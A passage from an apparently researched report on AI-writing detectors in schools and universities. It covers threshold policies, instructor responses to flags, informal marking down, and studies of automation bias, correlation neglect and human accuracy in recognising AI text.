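| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

In 2026, students whom staff pursued averaged 61.9% across the three exams, and the others averaged 73.5%. Students with one suspect assignment averaged 69.4%, those with five 59.0%, and those with eight or more 54.4%.

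These results are good evidence that Argus detects something that spread along with AI assistants. The course had the same instructor and similar homework throughout. Some students in 2020 presumably also had earlier programming experience or an unusual style, yet the average H-score was close to zero. But a low average can hide a few high scores, and the highest scores before 2026 were between 40 and 45.

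The exam results are much weaker evidence about any one student. A correlation of −0.537 means that H-scores account for about 29% of the variation in exam results, so many students don't fit the pattern. Struggling students may also be more likely to turn to AI, and they would do badly in exams either way. Students with only one suspect assignment scored four points below those whom staff did not pursue, so the exam results do little to confirm the decisions about them. The results also don't validate the human review, because the gap might have been much the same if staff had pursued the 267 students with the highest H-scores without reading any code.

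Purdue's reviewers also had evidence that readers of essays usually lack. Argus can point them to 40 lines that appeared in two minutes, or to a comment that mentions ChatGPT. They can judge this evidence without trusting the H-score, and the student can try to explain it. An essay detector can highlight sentences, but a reader can check little about them except their style. Argus therefore supports the case for triage where the school already has separate evidence about how each student worked, but it doesn't show that a reviewer could learn much from 90 seconds with a flagged essay.

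### How thresholds and long queues make triage nearly automatic

A school that uses triage has to decide how many students to review. Purdue reviewed the 300 students at the top of its ranking. Fixing the number keeps the workload predictable, but it makes 300 students suspects even if nobody cheats. If staff had applied the same rule in 2022, when the average H-score was 0.5, most of the students they reviewed would presumably have been honest. The rule is safe only if reviewers are willing to clear nearly everyone they review.

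With a fixed threshold, the review workload grows as more students use AI. Suppose a detector flags 15% of 10,000 essays, and reading the drafts and talking to the student takes half an hour per essay. Staff then need 750 hours. If they have only 100, they can raise the threshold, leave some flags unexamined, or spend four minutes on each. If they choose four minutes, a person still signs every decision but bases it mostly on the score.

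Schools and teachers use very different thresholds, and often don't base them on error rates among their own students. Shaffer's help page for a community college, *What is the threshold for a student using AI*, puts it at 20%, although Turnitin uses that figure only to decide which scores to display. The Ohio teacher in NPR's report uses 50% on GPTZero. Atamhenwan, who tested Turnitin on 81 essays, told Times Higher Education that scores, particularly those above 60%, should be "one key indicator" among others.

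A rule at Geneva College in Pennsylvania sounds like triage but comes close to an automatic decision. According to the college's *FAQ* (2025), its online degree programmes investigate every paper with a Turnitin score of 25% or more. Administrators run the paper through at least two other detectors, such as ZeroGPT and GPTZero. If the results are inconsistent, the instructor grades the paper as usual. If they are consistent (for example, the other detectors also return 25% or more), the administrators record a violation and the instructor shows the student Turnitin's report.

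The student can submit outlines, drafts or a version history as proof within 48 hours of the instructor's request. For a first violation, a student who doesn't supply proof gets a warning and must submit a new version that scores below 25% or receive a zero. A second violation takes 10% off the assignment grade, and later ones can lead to failing the course or being dismissed from the college.

Geneva's procedure technically complies with Turnitin's warning, because no single score is the sole basis for the finding. But the investigation consists of comparing scores, and the scores measure different things. Turnitin's 25% is a share of sentences, while GPTZero reports a probability. GPTZero's chief executive told NPR that a score under 50% means the text is more likely to be human, yet at Geneva a GPTZero score of 30% could help confirm a violation.

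The decision isn't fully automatic, because the student's drafts can still change the outcome and the first penalty is mild. In practice, though, the student has to disprove a finding based on scores. Bassett and colleagues cite Geneva's 25% rule as an example of relying on detectors in isolation. They quote only the promise to investigate, which on its own would be triage, but the rest of the procedure largely supports their description.

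Geneva also encourages students to run a rewritten paper through free detectors before they resubmit it. Melbourne warns its students against such tools because some are very inaccurate and many exist to sell "humanisers". The Maryland student in NPR's report now checks all her homework with several detectors and rewrites any of her own sentences that they flag. This adds about half an hour to each assignment, a burden that counts of false accusations don't include.

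Schools disagree about whether a second detector helps. Liberty University's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Integrity* bars investigators from using any detector except Turnitin, which it considers highly reliable. It also recommends giving students the benefit of the doubt on technical or data-heavy writing, where false flags are more likely.

A threshold can also override a teacher's knowledge of a student. In an essay reposted by EdCentral, a lecturer describes marking an anonymous paper that had an AI-detection score of 100%, then learning that it came from a student whose work had been consistently excellent before ChatGPT existed. University policy required the lecturer to refer high scores for misconduct. The student objected that university-approved support software had some generative features.

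Smith argues against a single threshold partly because of cases like this, and wants teachers to consider the assignment, its length and the student's needs. But teachers may struggle to interpret a score in context. Smith suggests that a higher AI score on a research paper might mean it cites a more appropriate amount of evidence. That would make sense for Turnitin's similarity score, which quotations raise, but citing more sources shouldn't raise the AI score.

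Hao prefers shared institutional rules to ad hoc decisions by instructors. A school can combine the two by setting in advance which scores lead to a closer look and what staff must examine, then deciding each case on its evidence. The lecturer's university was wrong to let the score trigger a misconduct referral before anyone had taken that closer look.

### The case against any use of scores

Bassett and colleagues conclude that schools should not use AI detectors at all, even to choose which essays to examine. They argue that nobody can verify a score on real student work, because no outside evidence can conclusively confirm whether AI wrote an essay. Spam filters and medical tests also deal in probabilities, but people can check their results independently.

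They also argue that a flag can bias how a teacher judges the essay afterwards. A teacher who has seen one may look for supposed signs of AI, such as em dashes, tidy lists or the word "delve", and will often find some, because AI models learned these habits from human writing. The teacher may then count them as independent support for the score and overlook evidence against it, such as personal details in the essay. Even a confession doesn't validate the score, according to Bassett and colleagues, because a student may confess under pressure.

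Vendors often defend detectors by analogy. Chechitelli compares them to health screening and airport metal detectors, which people use despite false alarms. *AI detectors in education*, a collection by Bassett and the same colleagues, discusses metal detectors and smoke detectors under the heading "Threadbare analogies". A metal detector can be crude because a guard can search the traveller and almost always find out quickly whether a knife or a belt buckle set it off. No check on a flagged essay is as quick and reliable, so the value of triage depends on how close drafts and oral checks come to that standard.

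The lack of verification is a stronger objection to punishing students on a score than to using the score for triage. A school can know from tests on texts of known origin that flagged essays are more likely to be AI-written, even if it can't confirm each flag. But verification also helps institutions learn from mistakes. A hospital often finds out later which screening results were wrong, while a school that wrongly punishes a student may never find out and could keep using a bad threshold for years.

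Bassett and colleagues are not entirely consistent about triage. When they discuss the standard of proof, they list detector results among "flags that may warrant further investigation", which is the triage position. They add that no combination of the listed evidence, which also includes changes in writing style and missing drafts, could ever make misconduct more likely than not. That claim is too strong, because at many plausible base rates a flag from an accurate detector is enough by itself to make AI authorship more likely than not.

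*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes a mathematical case for a milder conclusion. A detector that sees only the text must give the same result for identical essays, whoever wrote them. If some students' writing overlaps with AI output, a detector can't catch nearly all AI text without flagging some of theirs. A standard inequality makes this precise:

false positive rate for a group ≥ true positive rate − distance between the group's writing and AI text

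The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.95 and the detector catches 97% of AI text, it must also flag at least 2% of the essays that the group's students wrote themselves. Nobody knows the distance for real groups of students, so the inequality doesn't show that false flags are common. This limit doesn't apply to drafts and conversations because they add information that isn't in the text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* therefore opposes using scores as sole or primary evidence, and recommends that schools measure false positive rates for different groups of students before using a detector.

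The main reply to Bassett and colleagues is that without detectors, teachers would still suspect students but would have less information. An article on the technology site Stuff reports that repeated studies have found that teachers and other experts cannot reliably identify AI text, despite their confidence. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* warns that even trained educators can misjudge who wrote a text. In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay (2026) describes regularly referring suspected students for misconduct because he feared missing AI-written essays. When he was falsely accused himself, he began to doubt whether he could recognise AI text at all.

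Some people are much better than others at spotting AI-generated text. Bassett and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues in which people who often used AI for writing were highly accurate. But if skill varies this much, a student's chance of facing suspicion depends on who marks the essay. A detector applies the same threshold to everyone, and researchers can measure its false positive rate, whereas hardly anyone measures an individual lecturer's.

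This is a good reply to a school that bans detectors but lets staff refer students on a hunch. It is weaker against Bassett and colleagues, who reject stylistic hunches too and want schools to redesign assessment instead of policing unsupervised work. The reply also depends on scores replacing suspicion, when they may add to it. A detector scans every essay, including those no marker would have doubted, so its false flags add to any honest essays that markers wrongly suspect by themselves.

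A flag may bias a reviewer's later judgement, as may any first signal, including a hunch, but a school can guard against this when the signal is a score. It can give the reviewer a mix of flagged and unflagged essays, with their drafts, and withhold the scores until the reviewer has judged the essays. If the reviewer finds problems equally often in both groups, the flags are probably adding little. At Purdue and Geneva, reviewers know the scores from the start.

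## What instructors do when a score points to AI

Triage depends on instructors responding to flags as the policy expects. An instructor who sees a high score can ignore it, talk to the student, report the case to the institution, or lower the mark without making an accusation. Vendors and universities recommend talking to the student first and reporting the case if suspicion remains. Most evidence about what instructors do comes from surveys and interviews, in which they may describe themselves as more careful or consistent than they are. Researchers have rarely observed instructors directly.

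### Markers who could see Turnitin's score

*Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education* (Perkins, Roe and colleagues, 2023) describes a study at a private university in Southeast Asia. The researchers had GPT-4, then a new model, answer 22 business-school assignments and submitted the papers under a fictitious student's name, alongside 963 genuine ones. Most of the university's students are not native English speakers, so the researchers told the model to use simpler language and add a few grammatical errors.

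In one study, 15 markers could see Turnitin's score for each paper. They knew they would receive some fake papers, and the researchers asked them to grade as usual and report any suspected AI use through the normal misconduct process. Turnitin found some AI text in 20 of the 22 fake papers (91%), but the markers reported only 12 (54.5%). In three of those 12 cases, the marker recognised the paper as one of the researchers' fakes.

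| Turnitin score | Fake papers | Reported | Reported and recognised as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–100% | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 20–69% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1–19% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 91% and 54.5% exaggerates how often markers ignored a flag, because the 91% includes a paper that scored only 4%. Under Turnitin's current display threshold of 20%, there were 15 flagged papers, and markers reported 10 of them. One of the five unreported papers had scored 100%. The researchers later asked about the three unreported papers that had scored 70% or more and learned that the markers had thought them genuine.

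Markers seem to have given more weight to high scores. They recognised three papers as fakes. Of the rest, they reported 8 of the 11 that scored at least 70% and only 1 of the 8 that scored less. But papers with high scores may also have read more like AI text, so the markers might have reported them anyway.

At this university, a report only started an investigation, in which central staff could examine drafts, compare the paper with the student's earlier work and hold a viva before imposing any penalty. A marker who didn't report a paper with a score of 100% therefore prevented the closer look that triage is supposed to provide. Under-reporting may be worse in ordinary marking, since these markers were looking for fakes and knew that a report might not affect a real student. But they were also using Turnitin's AI detector for the first time, and instructors who are used to it may respond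 differently.

The study can't show how instructors treat false flags. The researchers knew the origin of only the 22 fake papers, all of which should have been reported, so a marker who reported every paper with a score above zero would have looked excellent. Markers also reported some genuine students, citing Turnitin's scores in support, but Perkins and colleagues kept the number confidential, and nobody knows for certain which of those students had used AI. If students wrote all 963 genuine papers themselves and Turnitin's false positive rate was 1%, about ten papers would have been falsely flagged, and markers could have reported anywhere from none to all of them.

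*Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023) describes a test in which instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 solutions to programming assignments, some by students and some by AI, without seeing detection scores. On average, they caught 69% of the AI solutions, and about a quarter of the solutions they attributed to AI were students' own. Scores on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error ranged from 40% for the worst judge to 100% for the best. An accurate detector might have helped the weaker judges, but a false flag might have made their mistakes worse.

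No published experiment seems to have randomised the detection score that instructors see. Such an experiment could give instructors the same human-written essay, show a random half of them a high score and the rest a low one, and count how many in each group would report the student. Any difference beyond chance would come from the score. Until someone runs this experiment, nobody can say how often a false flag leads an instructor to accuse a student they would otherwise have trusted.

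### How many instructors use detectors

The best figures on detector use come from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights nonprofit that surveys teachers of grades 6 to 12. In its 2025 report, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee), 43% of teachers said they regularly used a detector in the 2024–25 school year, which NPR cites as "more than 40%". More than a quarter had tried a detector without using it regularly, and about a quarter had never used one.

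Earlier surveys show an uneven trend. CDT's *Survey Research on Teacher Experiences* (2024) reports that regular use of detectors rose from 38% in August 2023 to 68% that December. K-12 Dive reports that it was back to 39% in the next survey. Teachers are unlikely to have adopted detectors and abandoned them so quickly. The 68% comes from a smaller poll of 460 teachers, in which maths teachers reported more detector use than English teachers (79% against 57%). Detectors mostly check prose, so the sample was probably unusual. The other three figures suggest that about two in five teachers use detectors regularly and that the share has grown slowly.

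Schools have been quicker to supply detectors than to explain what to do after a flag. In the December 2023 poll, 78% of teachers said their school provided or recommended a detector, but only 28% had received guidance on how to respond to suspected AI misuse. That poll may be unreliable, but two-thirds of teachers in the next one also lacked such guidance. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) found that most US states have issued AI guidance for schools, but few include concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating.

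We know more from surveys about what university staff suspect than about how they use detectors. Angehr, Bloem and colleagues (2026), in *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, surveyed more than 3,000 American college faculty in the summer of 2025. Of these, 74% believed their students used AI to write essays or papers, and 46% believed at least half did. Yet 79% were just starting to explore how to guide AI use in their classes or still needed help with it.

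In April 2025, The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, asked its faculty what score should lead to action, and 190 of 339 responded. According to the college's *Faculty Survey on the Use and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* (2025), almost 20% of respondents chose a threshold below 20%, although Turnitin did not report percentages in that range. They either didn't know how the display worked or were stating a principle they couldn't apply. Tenured faculty set a higher threshold on average than non-tenure-track faculty. At a college without a common threshold, the same score could lead to an inquiry in one course but not in another.

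### Ignoring, talking and reporting

*RESEARCH-AI* (2025) gives a rough idea of how university staff divide between these responses. In spring 2024, researchers at Pennsylvania State University asked faculty how they had approached, or would approach, a student they suspected of cheating with AI. They sorted the 69 answers into categories:

| Approach | Share of answers | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
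| Rule-based | 39.1% | Following policy, often by failing or reporting the student |
| Integrity-focused | 24.6% | Discussing ethics and responsible AI use with the student |
| Collaborative | 20.3% | Talking and solving the problem together |
| Dismissive | 8.7% | Not pursuing the case, or relying on the assignment's instructions |

The study's own figures don't support its conclusion that faculty "overwhelmingly" rely on punitive approaches, since 45% of the answers were integrity-focused or collaborative, and both of those approaches centre on conversation. The categories also depend partly on judgement, since the two researchers who sorted the answers agreed only moderately at first and closely after discussing their differences.

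These percentages are self-reported, and the question mixed what instructors had done with what they would do. It also asked about suspicion in general, which may not have come from a detector. Only 85 of the university's more than 7,000 faculty took the survey. Volunteers for a survey about AI probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do, so the 8.7% may understate how many instructors let suspected cases pass.

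Some of the instructors who ignored flags doubted the detection tools, and others found the misconduct process too much work. Ignoring a flag can be reasonable, especially if the instructor knows the student's writing well, and it does not harm a student who was wrongly flagged. But if the flag is correct, nobody finds out that the student used AI.

Instructors may also fail to notice much of the AI use around them. In a survey at The Citadel, faculty most commonly reported suspecting unauthorised AI use one to five times a semester. The committee that ran the survey compared this with a study by Stone, in which 41.7% of 733 psychology students at another American university admitted using AI in explicitly banned ways. If The Citadel's students behave similarly, most of its faculty should have seen more than five cases.

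Talking to the student takes the instructor little effort and gives the student a chance to explain. The Ohio teacher who follows up GPTZero scores above 50% told NPR that about 75% of the students who used AI admit it when he asks. He then has them rewrite the essay for less credit. His figure is an impression, because he can't count the students who used AI and successfully denied it. But an admission gives him a reason for the penalty other than the score.

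Conversations don't always settle the matter. GPTZero also flagged an assignment by another student at the same school, whose first language is Mandarin. His teacher suggested Grammarly might have caused the flag. The student said he had written the assignment himself and used Grammarly only to clean up his writing. Such a conversation's value depends on whether the instructor is willing to believe the student. In the Penn State survey, students worried about false accusations and were close to neutral on whether their instructors would believe a denial.

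Reporting seems to be the rarest response, at least at The Citadel. Official policy there treats unauthorised AI use as an honour code violation, and 87% of the 190 survey respondents agreed that it is one. Yet only 10 (about 5%) had ever referred a student to the Honor Committee for it. None of the ten was an untenured professor on the tenure track, but only 26 such professors identified themselves in the survey. At a 5% referral rate, there would be about a one in four chance of finding none among them, so this is weak evidence that they avoid reporting for fear of harming their careers.

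Instructors have practical reasons not to report. Nowak (2026) interviewed ten members of misconduct panels at the University of York for *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct* and reported that panel members face growing caseloads alongside their other work. An instructor may also expect the case to fail. At The Citadel, 10 of the 29 AI cases referred in two years ended in a finding against the student. One instructor complained that the committee had not accepted Turnitin's result as sufficient evidence, and another suggested abolishing the honour code and letting instructors handle such cases themselves.

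The committee that rejected Turnitin's result as proof was following Turnitin's own advice. But the more a formal process requires of instructors, the more tempted they are to avoid it. If a university tightens its rules of evidence without making cases easier to handle, instructors may report fewer cases and impose more penalties privately.

In CDT's December 2023 survey, 72% of teachers who regularly used a detector knew of a student at their school who had faced negative consequences over AI, compared with 48% of those who didn't use one. Detectors may lead to more punishments, but teachers may also turn to detectors because their school already has more cases. CDT's surveys don't show who imposed the penalties or how, and because the question covered the whole school, the respondents themselves may not have punished anyone.

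Laird and colleagues report that in the two most recent surveys, 35% to 38% of teachers knew of a student who had lost credit for an assignment after the school established that the student had cheated with AI. Between 12% and 17% knew of an accusation that nobody could prove or that turned out to be wrong. These figures don't show what share of accusations are false, because many teachers may know of the same case. They also exclude mistakes that nobody discovered.

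### Marking down without an accusation

An instructor who suspects AI use can also simply give a lower mark. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* (2025) reports on a study by Luo and Dawson, who interviewed 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area. Some lowered marks when they believed a student had used AI, even on assignments that allowed it. Humanities lecturers were more likely to do so.

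One interviewee argued that if two assignments were equally good, the student who had worked without AI was more capable and deserved the higher mark. When the interviewers pointed out that the guidelines allowed AI use if students declared it, academics changed their minds. They had apparently been applying their own rule, which nobody had told the students about.

These interviews show that some instructors mark work down informally, but not how often. They also concern suspected or declared AI use in general, so they don't show how much detection scores contribute. The Citadel's survey suggests the practice may be common. A reduced grade on the assignment, including a zero, was the penalty faculty most often said they had imposed or would impose. Few of them had ever referred a student, so many of the reductions they had actually imposed were probably informal. The survey can't confirm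 this because it counted real and hypothetical penalties together.

In the Maryland case, a score led to a lower grade, but the student had seen the score, so she and her mother knew what to dispute. If the teacher had lowered the grade without comment, the student might have assumed her essay was weak.

The four responses protect a falsely flagged student to very different degrees:

| Response | Does the student learn of the suspicion? | Who else checks it? | What a false flag can cost the student |
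|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the flag | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Talking to the student | Yes | Usually nobody | Worry, and a penalty if the instructor doesn't believe them |
| Reporting the case | Yes | An investigator and a decision-maker | Worry and delay, and a penalty if the panel gets it wrong |
| Marking down informally | Often not | Usually nobody | A lower mark, with no chance to respond |

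The safeguards don't protect students from informal marking down because they all depend on an open allegation. A student can't produce drafts to answer a suspicion they haven't heard about, and the instructor doesn't have to show that misconduct is more likely than not, disclose the score or give reasons. The ombudsman could fault the panel's reasoning in the autistic student's case because there was a decision to examine. When an instructor gives a 58 instead of a 65, there is no such decision. There is also no misconduct record, so the university can't tell how many students its detector has harmed.

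The student can still appeal the mark, but may have little reason to and may not succeed. In the comments on the Times Higher Education article, a reader who had worked at several UK universities wrote that those universities automatically reject appeals against academic judgement. Another replied that students now do challenge such judgements, and that a suspicion of AI use isn't an academic judgement anyway. The second reader has a good point, but a student can use it in an appeal only if they know that the suspicion affected the mark.

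Even when students appeal, the central administration may never hear of it. Ten respondents at The Citadel said a student had appealed a grade they gave for AI plagiarism, and four of those grades changed. The provost's office had records of only two AI-related appeals in the previous two years. Instructors, department heads and deans can settle appeals themselves, which may explain much of the difference.

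An instructor who is unsure whether AI wrote an essay may see a small deduction as a fair compromise that avoids having to decide. Suppose the instructor thinks there is a 30% chance that AI wrote the essay against the rules, and takes off five marks instead of reporting it. That penalty is too large if the student wrote the essay and probably too small if AI did. On the balance of probabilities, a 30% suspicion doesn't justify any deduction.

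Instructors can still mark down faults in the work itself. Another reader of the article says that AI-written essays often lose marks for clichés, slightly wrong references and misconceptions that the lectures had corrected. A marker can penalise all of these without deciding who wrote the essay, provided they would do the same for a student they trusted. Luo and Dawson would also allow a lower mark when AI use prevents students from showing the skill that the assignment tests. In a language course, for example, AI-written sentences can't show that the student can write in that language. This is a sensible rule for declared AI use, but if the student denies using AI, the instructor still has to establish that they did.

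It is hard to judge quality without being affected by a visible score. Markers in Perkins and colleagues' study criticised some of the fake papers for a confusing style or a lack of personality, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Turnitin's scores had prompted those comments. There was no sign of a hidden penalty in the marks, which averaged 51.7 for the papers that markers reported and 52.6 for those they didn't. One marker reported a paper with a Turnitin score of 80% and still gave it 75 out of 100, a first-class mark. But these markers had an easy way to report their suspicions and knew that researchers would see their marks, so they had less reason than usual to lower marks informally.

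Withholding detection scores can keep reviewers from being biased by a flag, and it would help with marking too. If instructors saw the score only after submitting a mark, they could still talk to the student or report the case, but any later change to the mark would be visible and would need a reason. To look for hidden penalties in past marking, a university could have a second marker grade a sample of essays without seeing the scores, then check whether the original marks were lower than the second marker's only for flagged essays.

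## Whether a human reviewer catches a wrong score

Triage protects a falsely flagged student only if the reviewer is willing and able to overturn the flag. No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers of AI-detection scores do this. Perkins and colleagues came closest, but the only submissions whose origin they knew were AI-written. The best evidence comes from similar tasks, such as teachers correcting a grade or doctors reading an X-ray with an AI system's help.

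The usual worry about human reviewers is automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. In a school, a reviewer could uphold a false flag or let an AI-written essay through because its score was low.

### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

The closest experiment with teachers is about grades, not authorship. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, surveyed 1,339 school teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and the grade already given, 5 out of 10. Some teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given this grade, and the others read that an AI grading system had.

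The grade was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Teachers then gave the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

| Version | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
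|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% larger. This figure adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age and region. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label had no detectable effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one in either direction.

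The harsh version is more relevant to detection scores, because a flag is also a machine's judgement against the student. Teachers could work out the fair grade from the list in seconds, yet even those who thought a colleague had graded the work ended up 1.39 points away from it on average, nearly half the original error, so the label wasn't the main problem. They may have been anchoring, or staying too close to the first number they saw. Since every teacher saw a grade, the experiment can't show how much of the gap this explains. If anchoring is the cause, a colleague's suspicion could mislead a reviewer almost as much as a detector's score.

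The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and little or no effect on the others. Some of these differences could be chance. On average, the teachers were neutral about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03 on a scale from −5 to 5) and somewhat unwilling to let it grade (−1.03 on the same scale). So a reviewer who distrusts detectors in general may still accept a particular score.

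Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI grader as competent. This explanation is less secure than the main result because teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading, and on average they rated the AI grader's ability below the colleague's in both versions.

A university can't use the 22% to predict how many false flags its reviewers will uphold. A reviewer with a flagged essay has no answer key, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of uncertainty could make people rely on the machine more or judge more independently. The Greek teachers' decisions also had no consequences for a real student, and someone about to accuse a student of misconduct might take more care. Still, expertise and an easily visible error probably aren't enough to make university reviewers fully correct a machine either.

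### Correlation neglect

A reviewer can also make a mistake without deferring to the machine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI system's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five specialists.

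The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the system's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the system was confident and fell when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the system had not used, reduced their error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayes' rule in odds form:

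log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to their own evidence (d = 1) and to the new information the AI prediction adds to it (b = 1). Automation bias means giving the prediction more weight than one's own evidence, so that b is larger than d. The radiologists did the opposite and gave the prediction much too little weight, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.87.

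They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake, called correlation neglect, can make decisions worse because it leads people to count some evidence twice or even adjust in the wrong direction. Underweighting a good prediction makes it less useful but can't make decisions worse, because the person still adjusts in the right direction.

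Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and students wrote the other 900. An instructor reviewing a flagged essay considers polished prose a sign of AI. Of the AI-written essays, 90 are polished, and so are 90 of the students' own. Polish is therefore nine times as common in AI-written essays (90% versus 10%), which gives it a likelihood ratio of 9. A rather poor detector also flags 90 essays from each group, so its flag has the same likelihood ratio.

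An instructor who treats an essay's polish and its detector flag as independent evidence will multiply the 1 to 9 odds that AI wrote it by 9 twice, giving odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. But if the detector responds only to polish, it flags the same 180 essays that the instructor finds polished, so the flag adds no information. Students wrote half of those essays themselves, so the correct probability is 50%.

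In practice, the signals a detector and a reviewer rely on usually overlap only in part. Suppose the detector flags 85 of the 90 polished AI-written essays and 45 of the 90 polished human ones, and its other flags fall on plainer essays. The chance that AI wrote a polished, flagged essay is then 85/130, or 65%. Half of the 90 falsely flagged students write polished prose, compared with a tenth of all honest students. A reviewer who sees only flagged essays should therefore expect even the honest ones to look suspicious.

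A more accurate detector reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a false positive rate of 1%, the flag alone makes it 91% likely that AI wrote the work. An instructor who counts polish as separate evidence will raise this to 99%, even if polish adds no information beyond the flag.

Some detectors do flag polished human writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that chatgpt-detector-roberta flagged 56% of formal essays at a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate. The proposed explanation is again low perplexity, because careful professional prose is more predictable than casual writing. Commercial detectors have made far fewer mistakes on old student essays, so they probably confuse polished writing with AI text less often.

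Physicians in another experiment made both of the radiologists' mistakes. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients with possible urinary tract infections in *AI adoption by human experts*. The physicians adjusted their beliefs 41% less after an AI prediction than after an equally accurate result from a dipstick, a familiar urine test. About a third largely ignored the AI. When physicians saw the AI prediction together with a second signal that added no new information, they still counted the second signal.

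These doctors gave AI too little weight, while the Greek teachers deferred to it more than to a colleague. The results are compatible because the studies compared AI with different things. People may trust an AI system more than a colleague but less than a familiar test or their own judgement. An instructor who has used Turnitin's similarity score for years may well treat its AI score more like a familiar test such as the dipstick.

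People may also check less carefully when an AI prediction has high confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight overall but put in less effort when the predictions were confident. If reviewers behave similarly, an essay with a score of 100% could get the least scrutiny, even though a false flag at that level is the hardest for a student to overcome.

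### How well people recognise AI text unaided

A reviewer who relies on reading the essay must recognise AI text, and most people are poor at this. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of tests of this skill, includes one in which 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of 17-year-old students. They were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. In another test, 17 people who judged application statements were right 56% of the time. But two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%.

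Admissions officers fall in between. Isley and colleagues had five of them each rate up to 100 essays, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given a random pair of one AI-written and one human-written essay, the officers would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. GPTZero also flagged 67.8% of the essays they thought were AI-written. Because GPTZero can be wrong, some of the officers' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments.

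In a sample that is half AI-written, 67.8% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If only 10% of essays were AI-written, an officer's suspicion would be right about 19% of the time. If a detector's flag is already 91% likely to be right, the officer's agreement would raise this to about 95%, but only if the officer and the detector made unrelated mistakes.

People who often use AI for writing can be much better at recognizing AI-written text than people who never do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge human-written magazine and newspaper articles and AI-written articles with the same titles. The four who never used AI for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. The five who often used it identified 93% of the AI articles and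 mislabeled 3% to 4% of the human ones. None of them received training or feedback.

The inexperienced readers' average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not much below the experts' 4.4, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The inexperienced readers took unusual or "fancy" words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, though both are common in good academic writing. They also expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite is true. The experts knew which particular words and sentence patterns AI models overuse.

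Even among the experts, individual false positive rates ranged from 1.3% to 12% over all 300 articles in the study, and one expert missed about 40% of the AI articles. One expert who had never used the AI model Claude wrongly suspected 30% of the human articles in the batch that mixed them with Claude's. These were hand-picked readers judging professional journalism, and the AI models are now old. The study shows that some people can do the task well, but a university can't assume that its own lecturers are among them.

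### Whom readers suspect

Reviewers may also suspect some students more readily than others. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments in which participants read press releases supposedly written by freelancers, whose names and photographs were varied to suggest different genders, races or nationalities. Participants rated the writing and said whether they suspected AI use and how likely they would be to hire the writer.

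Kadoma and colleagues found some evidence that participants suspected men of using AI more than women, and writers with East Asian names more than those with names typical of white Americans. They report no such difference between Black and white men. They also did not find that any group got lower ratings or fewer offers than another, but suspected writers in every group tended to have lower ratings and worse hiring prospects. Participants knew nothing else about the writers, so an instructor who knows a student well may be less influenced by a name. A marker in a large course who has never met the student is in a position more like the participants'.

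If reviewers do suspect international students more, a fair detector would not be enough to protect them. A reviewer could dismiss a false flag on a domestic student's work but accept one on an international student's.

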